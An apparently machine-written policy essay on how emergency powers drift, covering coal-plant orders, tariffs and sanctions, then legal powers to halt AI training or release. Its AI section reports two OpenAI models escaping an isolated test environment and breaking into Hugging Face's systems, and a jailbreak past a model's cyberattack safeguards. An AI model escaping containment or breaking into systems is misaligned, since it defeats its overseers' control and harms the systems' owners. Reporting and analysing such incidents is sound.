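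The FDA does not normally announce holds, so outsiders would struggle to detect a gradual change in how it uses them. But in June 2025 it announced that it was halting new trials that sent American patients' cells to be genetically engineered in China and other countries it considered hostile. It said some patients had not known where their cells were going, which is a proper concern for a regulator of drug trials. It also cited the risk that foreign governments could misuse Americans' genetic data, which has more to do with national security.

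Congress has used the same approval process for a moral purpose beyond protecting patients. Since 2015, a clause in the annual spending laws has prevented the FDA from accepting applications for trials that would create genetically modified babies. Congress chose this wider use openly, though, and has to renew it each year.

### Section 202(c): ninety days at a time

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act of 1935 lets the energy secretary order a power plant to run in an emergency, such as a sudden increase in demand or a shortage of electricity. An order that may conflict with environmental law expires after 90 days at most. But the secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time if he decides the emergency requires it, and the law doesn't limit the number of renewals.

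Earlier secretaries used the power occasionally, mainly during storms and other large disruptions, according to Inside Climate News. The Michigan attorney general's office said no earlier secretary had used it to delay a plant's retirement unless the utility or a local government body asked, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration leans on coal power plants to address rising energy demand*.

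In May 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open, about a week before its owner planned to close it, and he has renewed the order repeatedly. The Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) quotes his August finding of an emergency in parts of the Midwest "due to a shortage of electric energy". Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) lists similar orders for coal plants in Colorado, Indiana and Washington state. Within about a year Wright had issued 13 orders, including some for an old oil and gas plant in Pennsylvania.

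The department argues that these orders prevented blackouts. In PBS News' *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (2026), a spokeswoman says Campbell supplied more than 650 megawatts every day from 21 January to 1 February 2026, during severe winter storms. This is evidence that the plant was useful in the storms, but weaker evidence of an emergency that began the previous May and continued through every season since.

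Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups sued. At the first hearing, on 15 May 2026, judges pressed both sides on how to define an energy emergency (Rives, 2026). *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (Danis, 2026) argued that the law gives the department no authority to decide which kinds of power plant the country should have.

On 11 September the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit ruled unanimously against the Department of Energy. Judge Cornelia Pillard described the power as "a narrow, last-resort backstop" for situations that need immediate federal action, and noted that states are normally responsible for ensuring an adequate supply. The court warned that the department's reading of "emergency" would invite "frequent federal interventions" (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant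 retirement as overstep*).

American judges rarely reject a government's claim that an emergency exists, but Section 202(c) made doing so easier because, unlike most emergency statutes, it gives examples of what counts as an emergency.

The ruling came almost 16 months after the first order, and on 13 November the department issued its seventh order for the same plant (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). If this one runs for 90 days, Campbell will have stayed open more than 20 months past its planned closure. A group of states led by West Virginia asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had limited the department "at a hard moment for the grid" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*). Howland (2026) reported on 8 December that the court had rejected the department's own attempt to overturn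 the decision (*DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*).

The cost of keeping Campbell open rose from as much as $180 million in March 2026 to about $259 million in September and more than $300 million in November. Danis points out that electricity customers will have to pay even if a court overturns the orders. A series of short orders can therefore cost about as much as one long order, and each may expire before a court rules on it.

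### Well designed, or merely waiting?

In 2024, Section 202(c) would probably have seemed like an emergency power that had stayed narrow. It was 89 years old, it had a 90-day limit, and officials had mostly used it in storms. Wright then began using it differently, though Congress had not changed the text. One of the tariff laws that Trump revived in 2026 had seemed harmless for even longer.

Little or no use of an emergency law is therefore good evidence of sound design only if somebody in power had a reason to use it and chose not to. In 2020, British ministers wanted sweeping powers but did not use the 2004 Act, saying they feared a legal challenge. Even this case is ambiguous, because the 1984 Act was available and easier to use. Without it, ministers might have taken the legal risk, and the test that excluded the 2004 Act would have been easier to meet.

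The records of the NRC, the FAA and the FDA are more informative than those of powers that were never used, because these agencies have issued stop orders over many years and under presidents of both parties. But presidents have usually had little to gain from closing a reactor or suspending a drug trial, so the records don't show how well the limits would hold if a president had more to gain. The disputed flight cuts and the restrictions on sending cells to China both date from 2025, so it is too early to tell whether they are exceptions or the start of a change.

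## Why some powers drifted and others did not

The table sets the main cases side by side. Its last column lists the dimensions of drift that clearly moved.

| Power | Trigger | Target | Tool | Who decides? | How does it end? | Money or concessions? | What moved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWEA, section 5(b), to 1977 | War or any declared emergency | Foreign dealings, later also domestic ones | "Regulate" or prohibit | President | No end date | Both, in 1971 | All five |
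| IEEPA sanctions | "Unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad | Governments, later individuals | Freeze property, ban dealings | President | Lapses yearly unless he renews it | Concessions | Trigger, target, duration, purpose |
| IEEPA tariffs | Same | Nearly all trading partners | Import duties | President | Court ruling after a year | Both | Trigger, target, tool, purpose |
| Border wall emergency, 2019 | Emergency requiring troops | Military construction budget | Move money | President and defence secretary | Next president ended it | Money | Purpose |
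| Section 232 | Imports that threaten security | Oil, later steel, cars and furniture | "Adjust" imports | President, after a Commerce finding | No end date | Both | Target, purpose |
| Chip export controls | Security or foreign policy | Chinese buyers, American sellers | Require a licence | Commerce Department | Officials lift them | Both | Tool, purpose |
| British freezing order, 2008 | Economic harm or threat to life, from abroad | Icelandic bank | Freeze assets | Treasury, then Parliament | Two years at most | No | Purpose, as ministers had presented it |
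| French state of emergency | Imminent danger or calamity | Terrorism suspects, later activists | House arrest, searches | Government, then parliament | Date set by statute | No | Target, tool, duration, purpose |
| Hungarian state of danger | Listed crises, with war abroad added in 2022 | Almost anyone | Decrees that override statutes | Government, later with parliament | From late 2022, 180 days per vote | Protected a disputed tax | All five |
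| Canada's Emergencies Act | Defined security threat | Protesters | Ban assemblies, freeze accounts | Cabinet, then Parliament | 30 days unless renewed | No | Trigger, if the rulings stand |
| Britain's Civil Contingencies Act | Urgent need that other laws cannot meet | Anyone | Almost any regulation | Ministers, then Parliament | 30 days at most | No | Nothing, as it is unused |
| US wage and price controls, 1970–74 | None | Businesses and workers | Limits on pay and prices | President | Expiry date | No | Nothing clear |
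| Orders to stop reactors, aircraft and drug trials | Technical hazard | One plant, model or trial | Halt an activity | Specialist regulator | Regulator accepts a remedy | No | Purpose, arguably, in 2025 |
| Section 202(c) orders | Electricity emergency, with examples | Power plants | Order a plant to run | Energy secretary | 90 days, renewable | No | Duration, purpose |

### The ratchet and its critics

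The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in 1987 that crises leave American government permanently larger. Government shrinks after each war or depression, but not to the size it would have reached without the crisis. Higgs was concerned more with the range of things a government controls than with its budget. In his account, leaders widen that range because the costs of a command are harder to see than those of a tax. Conscription, for example, looks cheaper than paying enough to attract volunteers. After the crisis, the new agencies and legal precedents remain, and people who have lived under the controls find them less alarming.

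TWEA fits Higgs's ratchet theory well, since its 1933 wording stayed in force for decades after the bank holiday. But the theory does not explain why Trump put tariffs on kitchen cabinets or used military money for a border wall, because neither followed a crisis on the scale Higgs had in mind. The wage and price controls mostly disappeared, which counts against the theory, but one expired power does not refute a theory about government as a whole. Higgs's point about hidden costs holds up better, because shoppers pay for a tariff through higher prices without seeing a tax bill, whereas the costs of price controls were obvious.

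The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that such a ratchet exists. In *Accommodating emergencies* (2003), they object that the theory has no mechanism to explain why executive power would rise in a crisis but not fall afterwards. They think long-term changes in technology and population better explain the growth of executive power, and they defend judges who defer to the executive in an emergency. In *Emergencies and Political Change* (2004), they add that crises can break up an unjust status quo, crediting the Civil War with the end of slavery and the Great Depression with social security.

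The mixed record in the table supports Posner and Vermeule's doubts about a general ratchet. But since *Chadha*, American emergency law has had the kind of mechanism they found missing, because the two-thirds rule makes an emergency much harder to end than to start. This doesn't refute them, since they were writing mainly about constitutional rights. Their case for deference also depends on the executive knowing more about the threat than judges do. That is likely after a terrorist attack but less so for a trade deficit, since the figures are public.

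### Who renews an emergency

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, blamed rules that let executives prolong emergencies. In 2004 he proposed limits to stop detention powers from becoming normal after terrorist attacks. An executive could act alone for a week or two. A majority vote in the legislature would then allow another two or three months, and further two-month extensions would need 60, then 70 and finally 80 per cent of the vote. Opposition members would control the oversight committees.

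Ackerman's rule, like the ARTICLE ONE Act, would have ended the border wall emergency within weeks. In Hungary, Orbán's two-thirds majority could have met a 60 per cent threshold but not a 70 per cent one, so the pandemic emergency would have needed opposition support within about six months. However, the same majority could have removed the rule from the constitution. The French National Assembly passed the first extension almost unanimously, far above any of Ackerman's thresholds.

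*Permanent Emergency* argues that constitutions cover how emergencies begin far more thoroughly than how they end. That weakness matters less for some powers than for others. Orders closing reactors have stayed narrow even though they need no renewal. The energy secretary's orders expire after 90 days, but he has kept renewing them himself. Who renews a power seems to matter more than how often it must be renewed.

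### Emergency powers as ordinary law

Kim Lane Scheppele's *Small Emergencies* (2006) argues that the United States has been in one kind of emergency or another almost continuously since the First World War, and has absorbed emergencies into ordinary public law. Scheppele rejects the idea that emergency rule is a separate condition with a clear beginning and end. Casey and colleagues quote Scheppele's view that laws such as IEEPA brought emergencies "inside the constitutional order".

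Governments in other countries have also put old emergency laws to new uses. *States of Emergency as a Script for Undermining Constitutional Government* (Scheppele, 2023) draws on case studies that the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, prepared in the early 1980s. Greece wrote emergency laws for 1946 to 1950 and used them again in 1967, although they conflicted with a newer constitution. India used special powers dating from 1965 in the very different emergency of 1975. In 1962 Colombia's parliament made all the temporary emergency decrees of 1949 to 1958 permanent.

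This account fits export controls and Hungary's conversion of decrees into statute. It explains how drift becomes permanent better than it predicts which powers will drift. Moving a power into ordinary law can also narrow it, as in France, where the 2017 law covered only terrorism. *Manufactured Emergencies*, a Yale Law Journal article, goes further than Scheppele and argues that marking off areas for emergency rule has "normalized adventurism" in them. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act is a counterexample, since ministers have never used it even though it covers almost every kind of crisis.

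### Evidence from hundreds of emergencies

*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, covers the emergency clauses of 351 national constitutions, some no longer in force, and codes 31 features of each. Bjørnskov and Voigt distinguish how easily a government can declare an emergency from what it gains by doing so, such as the power to censor the press or dissolve parliament.

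Bjørnskov and Voigt's most direct test of the ratchet, *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (2024), measured how quickly civil liberties and institutional quality returned to their earlier levels after 850 emergencies. A "fair share" of countries recovered very rapidly, which counts against a universal ratchet. Recovery took longer where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers, and some countries may never have fully recovered.

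Other samples also suggest that the size of the gain matters. In *Terrorism and Emergency Constitutions in the Muslim World*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) found that governments were more likely to declare emergencies when doing so was politically easy. After terrorist attacks, repression was more likely to increase where the constitution gave the government more discretion. They also examined natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011 and found that, for a given number of people affected, more died where the constitution granted greater emergency powers. Countries with such constitutions may differ in other ways, so the powers may not have caused the extra deaths, but the result is no evidence that the powers saved lives.

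*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) classed 115 of 853 emergency declarations as unlawful, about 13 per cent. It counted an emergency as unlawful if the government broke the rules for declaring it, exceeded its emergency powers or kept it in force past the constitutional time limit. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. In a subset of 97 emergencies over domestic events, the paper found more unlawful ones where the constitution listed more grounds for a declaration.

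*Contracting for Catastrophe*, by Voigt, reports that constitutions list more and more grounds for an emergency. The share of countries with emergency clauses also rose from about 70 per cent at the end of the Second World War to about 90 per cent by 2000.

Some results complicate the case for reform. Unlawful emergencies were more common where a second chamber had to approve the declaration, perhaps because a stricter constitution gives a government more rules to break. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were more likely in democracies, the opposite of the earlier pattern. More permissive emergency clauses raised the risk, but so did stronger rule of law.

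Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. In *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), they found that democracies were 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A later version, *Autocratization by Decree*, put the figure at 75 per cent for the same number of countries and the same years, so the estimate depends heavily on method. It is also uncertain whether emergencies cause the erosion, since a democracy already in trouble may be more likely to declare one.

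None of these studies measures whether a government used a power for a new purpose. In the introduction to their book, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) say they leave out ordinary statutes because governments can change them too easily. Most of the American powers in the table are statutes, so the findings apply to them only by analogy. The most useful finding for comparison is that countries took longer to return to normal when their leaders had more to gain from an emergency.

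### Six features that go with drift

| Feature | With drift | Without clear drift |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined trigger | TWEA, Section 232 | Wage and price controls, which needed no crisis at all |
| Broad verb | "Regulate" in TWEA and IEEPA | Civil Contingencies Act, which allows almost any regulation |
| Renewal by default | IEEPA sanctions | Reactor shutdowns, which last until the regulator lifts them |
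| A price for exemptions | Recent tariffs, chip licences | Oil import fees of the 1970s |
| Concentrated benefits | Metal tariffs, orders for coal plants | Drug trial holds, which may help a company's rivals |
| Targets who are foreign or few | Sanctions, French house arrests | Aircraft groundings, which can hit a single manufacturer |

No single feature separates the powers that drifted from those that did not. Vague triggers make drift possible but not likely, since by 2024 presidents had never used most of the powers that an emergency declaration makes available. A more precise trigger can still help judges afterwards, as it did in the Canadian and Michigan cases.

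The ability to charge for an exemption is probably the most important of the six, because it gives an official a reason to use a power even when the danger is slight. A president can impose a tariff, collect the revenue and then lower the rate in return for a trade deal. But drift can happen without charging for exemptions, as it did in the French emergency.

A power is more likely to stay in use when a small group gets most of the benefit. Steel producers asked for tariffs on more products, while the costs fell on many buyers. The extra cost of keeping the Michigan plant open is also spread across electricity customers.

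Foreign targets cannot vote, and small groups may attract little sympathy. Posner and Vermeule, in *Emergencies and Democratic Failure*, doubt that courts should give foreigners special protection in emergencies, because they think democracy fails no more often in emergencies than in normal times. But many sanctions last for years, so comparing emergencies with normal times is little help in judging them. Being few is less of a disadvantage for large companies such as Boeing and the owners of nuclear plants, which can afford lawyers and engineers to challenge an order.

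### Steel tariffs and grounded aircraft

Section 232 and the power to ground aircraft both let officials act on a finding of danger without declaring an emergency, and orders under both have no fixed end date. Both powers can also disrupt a large industry. Yet Section 232 drifted much further, so neither the lack of a declaration nor the lack of an end date can explain the difference.

One difference is what a target must do to get relief. Boeing had to change its flight-control software before the FAA would let the 737 MAX fly again. A foreign government can get a lower tariff on its cars by offering concessions in a wider trade deal, even if those concessions do nothing about the alleged threat from the cars. The FAA order with the most disputed purpose, the flight cuts during the 2025 government shutdown, could also have won a political concession, though this is only one case.

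The comparison does not prove that bargaining caused the difference, because the two powers differ in other ways. Engineers can test whether a repair works, but there is no equivalent test for national security. The FAA also identifies the hazard and decides how to respond, whereas under Section 232 Commerce makes the finding and the president decides what to do about it.

Section 232's history further complicates the explanation. In the 1970s its trigger was already vague and the government could already charge fees under it, yet presidents used it almost entirely on oil until 2018. Use of Section 202(c) changed just as abruptly in 2025. Officeholders' choices must explain part of the difference. Diamond calculates that Trump is on course to issue six and a half times as many emergency orders outside IEEPA this term as presidents have issued in the average term this century. A law's wording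 may be a better guide to how far a determined president can go than to when one will try.

### Fourteen cases and a judgment about purpose

Fourteen cases are too few to separate the effects of six features, especially since IEEPA has most of them. Nine of the fourteen are American. The cases are also well known, most of them because somebody objected to how a government used the power. A random sample of emergency laws would include many more that nobody has ever used.

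Identifying drift also requires judging what a law was for. Section 232 links national security to economic welfare, so a reader who takes that link seriously will find less drift in the steel tariffs than one who thinks mainly of military supplies. Drift is not always harmful. Notice & Comment's *Ad Law Reading Room* summarises an article by Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos, who argue that governments can use emergency powers for good under limited conditions. Someone who agrees with them might see drift in a particular case and still not want a law that would have prevented it.

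## Legal powers to stop AI training or release: what exists and what is proposed

No country appears to have enacted a power designed to stop AI training. The European Union can make a company withdraw a model from its market, and Chinese regulators can suspend a public AI service, but both powers apply mainly once a model is available. American state laws on advanced AI, including those in California and New York, deal mostly with transparency and incident reports. Federal officials have instead adapted older laws, and in June 2026 they used export controls to force two models off the market. Bills now before Congress would create an explicit power to block AI models, and one of them covers training.

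### Stopping training and stopping release

A developer trains a model by running huge amounts of data through thousands of chips, often for weeks. This sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Staff then test the model and may use it inside the company before release. Release means letting outsiders use the model on servers the developer controls or publishing the weights for anyone to copy.

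An order against release does not prevent damage that a model does before its release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). An order against training could come sooner, but officials would have to predict what an unfinished model will be able to do. Neither kind of order can recover copies of a model whose weights the developer has already published.

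Nobody can test a model before it is trained, so most proposals use a compute threshold, a number of operations above which a rule applies. The usual American figure is 10^26. A developer can work out in advance whether a training run will reach it by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the running time. A hundred thousand chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second, would reach it in about twelve days. But the threshold measures computation, and better training methods can produce an equally dangerous model with less of it.

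### Reporting rules borrowed from older laws

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the government direct industry towards defence needs and demand information from companies. On 30 October 2023 Joe Biden used the second power to make developers report to the Commerce Department on any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe how they protected the model's weights and give the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too.

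Commerce had long used the Act to survey defence suppliers, but the purpose had moved from checking whether industry could make enough of a product towards checking whether the product was safe. In September 2024 the department proposed making the reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*).

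A second reporting plan relied on IEEPA. In January 2021, Trump used the 2015 emergency over malicious cyber activity to order rules requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities. Biden's 2023 order added a requirement that the companies report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce proposed rules in January 2024 but did not complete them before Biden left office.

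The reports could not stop a training run, although a government has to know about a run before it can halt it. The cloud plan went further, because Trump's 2021 order also allowed Commerce to restrict or forbid accounts for particular foreign customers or countries. That could have ended a foreign company's training run on American servers, but it would not have affected an American developer.

### How export controls shut down two models

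On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required the AI company to get a licence before exporting or transferring its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered transfers to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

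Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence. It can send one without publishing a rule or asking for comments, and had previously used such letters to block chip sales to China. For this letter, it cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited export rules that let it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia will obtain an item.

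According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. It had seen the technique used to find a few minor software flaws, which it said other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

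*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. He said officials then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only after it refused.

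There were also other explanations for the order. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of its model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. Some people also saw the order as part of a feud that began when Anthropic tried to limit how the Pentagon used its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. Both facts make it harder to rule out a mixed motive, though neither disproves the security concern.

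### Is using a model an export?

The legal difficulty was that Anthropic's models run on its own servers, so a user abroad receives answers but never the weights. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

The Commerce Department had already said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it. The export rules fit model weights better than they fit remote access. The Biden administration added some weights to the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025.

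Commerce could answer that a foreign rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it millions of questions and training another model on the replies, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the treatment of ordinary software gives this argument little support as a precedent. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the export rules do not treat giving that version to a foreign employee as releasing the source code.

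Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggests another theory. The export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, so a model's instructions for a cyberattack might themselves count as controlled technology. This theory fits dangerous answers well, but it justifies cutting off every foreign user only if the company's safeguards cannot reliably block such answers, which was the point in dispute. The sanctions power in IEEPA would have been an even weaker basis, partly because of the exemption for informational materials that protected TikTok in 2020.

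Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued the U.S. government on 23 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). Three days later, Lutnick allowed selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Xinhua, 2026, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Because the controls have ended, a court may have nothing left to decide in the lawsuit.

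The shutdown lasted 19 days and did not forbid training, although losing access to the models could have slowed the foreign researchers who worked on them. It was new mainly because Commerce used a power over exports of goods and technology to control an online service. American customers lost that service along with foreign ones.

### The "voluntary" framework

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers of advanced AI would share new models with the government before release. Section 3(c) states that "nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing system. Just Security, a law and policy site, pointed out that the order also cited no statute that would have supported one.

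The June shutdown probably did not legally contradict that clause, which says only that the section itself creates no licensing power, because Commerce relied on a separate 2018 law. Adam Conner calls the shutdown a stark contradiction of the clause in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. His case is stronger in practice, because companies now know what may happen if they refuse a request.

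OpenAI's next release supports this view. On 26 June the company offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said it did so at the government's request. The administration approved a wide release in July. OpenAI might have agreed without the Anthropic letter, but it was negotiating two weeks after a competitor lost its best products overnight.

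The administration finished the framework in early August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether officials delay a release because of a danger or for some other reason.

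Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model. Anthropic, too, said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set by statute. Much of the dispute is therefore about who should hold such a power and under what rules.

### Article 93 of the EU's AI Act

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks.

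Under Article 93, the Commission can request steps to reduce a risk only if an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. The clause on withdrawal does not repeat that condition and requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, Article 93 therefore sets a looser test for withdrawal than for risk reduction, even though withdrawal is the strongest measure. A court might well read the conditions together and require the same level of concern for withdrawal.

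Before the Commission requests a measure under Article 93 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), its AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have a right to reasons and a hearing, under rules the EU wrote for product safety, and can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. Article 93 sets no end date for a restriction.

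The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Under the Act, such risks can arise during development, so the Commission might try to intervene in a training run by requesting measures to reduce risk. But the text never mentions stopping a run. The Commission has been able to use Article 93 since 2 August 2026 and does not appear to have done so.

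### Three bills in Congress

Of three main American proposals, only the FRONTIER Act, introduced by Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, expressly covers development. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, concerns models already in use. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed in the Senate by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to take part in tests run by the Energy Department. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* lists loss of control and "scheming behavior" among the dangers the tests would look for.

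| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Over $100 million of computing, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from the model | Over 10^26 operations |
| Trigger | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | A listed incident that has already occurred | Release without taking part in the tests |
| Who decides? | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | Nobody, since the ban is automatic |
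| What stops? | Development, release or internal use | Operation of the model or access to it | Release |
| How long? | 45 days, then 90 at a time | No end date | Until the developer complies; the programme ends after seven years unless renewed |
| Appeal | Hearing, then federal courts in Washington | Petition within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days | No stop order to appeal |
| Introduced | July 2026 | July 2026 | September 2025 |

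The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The model must also do something on a short list, such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. This definition is much more precise than IEEPA's "unusual and extraordinary threat". The word "imminent" narrows the bill less than it seems to, because the bill defines it as a "present or impending" risk, and a risk can be present for years before any disaster is close.

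An order under the bill would work in stages.

1. The Commerce Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary view of the danger. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
2. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order must come before then, and must wait for the hearing if the developer has asked for one. The Secretary therefore cannot prolong a shutdown by delaying the hearing.
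4. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, with new findings based on the facts at that point.
5. Every order states what would end it, and the Secretary must lift it once those conditions are met or the danger has passed.

Congress receives a copy of each order within three days but does not vote on it. The Secretary must consult a new under secretary for AI security, who cannot block the decision. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

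According to the summary, no federal official could use any other means to restrict an advanced model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might not have prevented the June shutdown, since Commerce could still have cited a different ground, such as foreign military intelligence.

The bill's definitions also leave some doubt about whether it covers unfinished models. A "frontier model" is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer could argue that the bill does not cover a run still below that number. The government could reply that the bill names development separately and applies to companies that have "initiated" such training. Officials may raise the threshold but not lower it, so Congress would have to change the law to cover smaller training runs if they became dangerous.

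The incidents that would trigger the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) include those that cause at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, and any case in which a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The unintended-goal clause requires no harm, so it could cover fairly ordinary malfunctions. But the bill excludes anything that happens in structured testing, and Tom's Hardware concludes that the Hugging Face break-in would probably not have qualified.

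A petition against a Kill Switch order would not suspend the order, and if the Secretary did not answer within five days, the petition would fail automatically. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, but the bill does not require the Secretary to say what would end the order. Each year the Secretary would revise the definitions of the companies and systems covered, and so could widen the law's reach without a vote.

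None of the three bills has become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on 23 July and lists no later action. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### A draft treaty that bans large training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and require monitoring of somewhat smaller runs. The hundred thousand chips in the earlier example would cross the limit in less than three hours. The draft would therefore require countries to register and monitor clusters with more computing power than about 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

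A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the ban until its members judged that development could continue safely. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the agreement would not require an official to find a danger in a particular model before the ban applied. Its drafters think such a finding might come too late, and they accept that the ban would stop many training runs that would have done no harm. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

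## How a power to stop AI training could drift, and which limits might hold

No government has yet used a law written to stop AI training, so predictions about how one would drift must be based on older powers. Several writers have warned about abuse, mostly in response to two events in 2026: the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk after it refused to drop its limits on military use of its AI.

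### Five ways a stop power could drift

The trigger could move from physical danger to economic rivalry. If a law let a president halt any model that threatened "national security", the president could probably make that shift without Congress amending the law. The same phrase helped presidents extend Section 232 from oil to kitchen cabinets. A government could argue that a cheap foreign model weakens the American companies that supply its armed forces, and it might be partly right. Dwarkesh Patel, an interviewer who covers AI, warns in Dwarkesh Podcast's *I'm glad the Anthropic fight is happening now* (2026) that even "catastrophic risk" is vague enough to help an authoritarian government. How vague the phrase is depends on the drafting, and the FRONTIER Act defines it quite narrowly.

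Lowering the compute threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^24 would extend the law to much smaller companies and perhaps some universities, because a thousand chips could reach the lower number in about twelve days. Officials might have a good reason to lower it. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of a vetoed California bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The paper concludes that a regulator should write the definition of covered models and update it regularly. Congress gave Franklin Roosevelt similar freedom in 1933 by letting him define "banking institution", and eight years later he applied the term to shops that sold refrigerators on credit.

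Officials could come to use the power to extract concessions from developers who want to avoid a halt, rather than to stop training. A developer ordered to stop just before a release would give up a lot to restart, and officials could ask for money, shares or favourable terms for the government. Trump's arrangement for Nvidia's H200 chips is the closest precedent.

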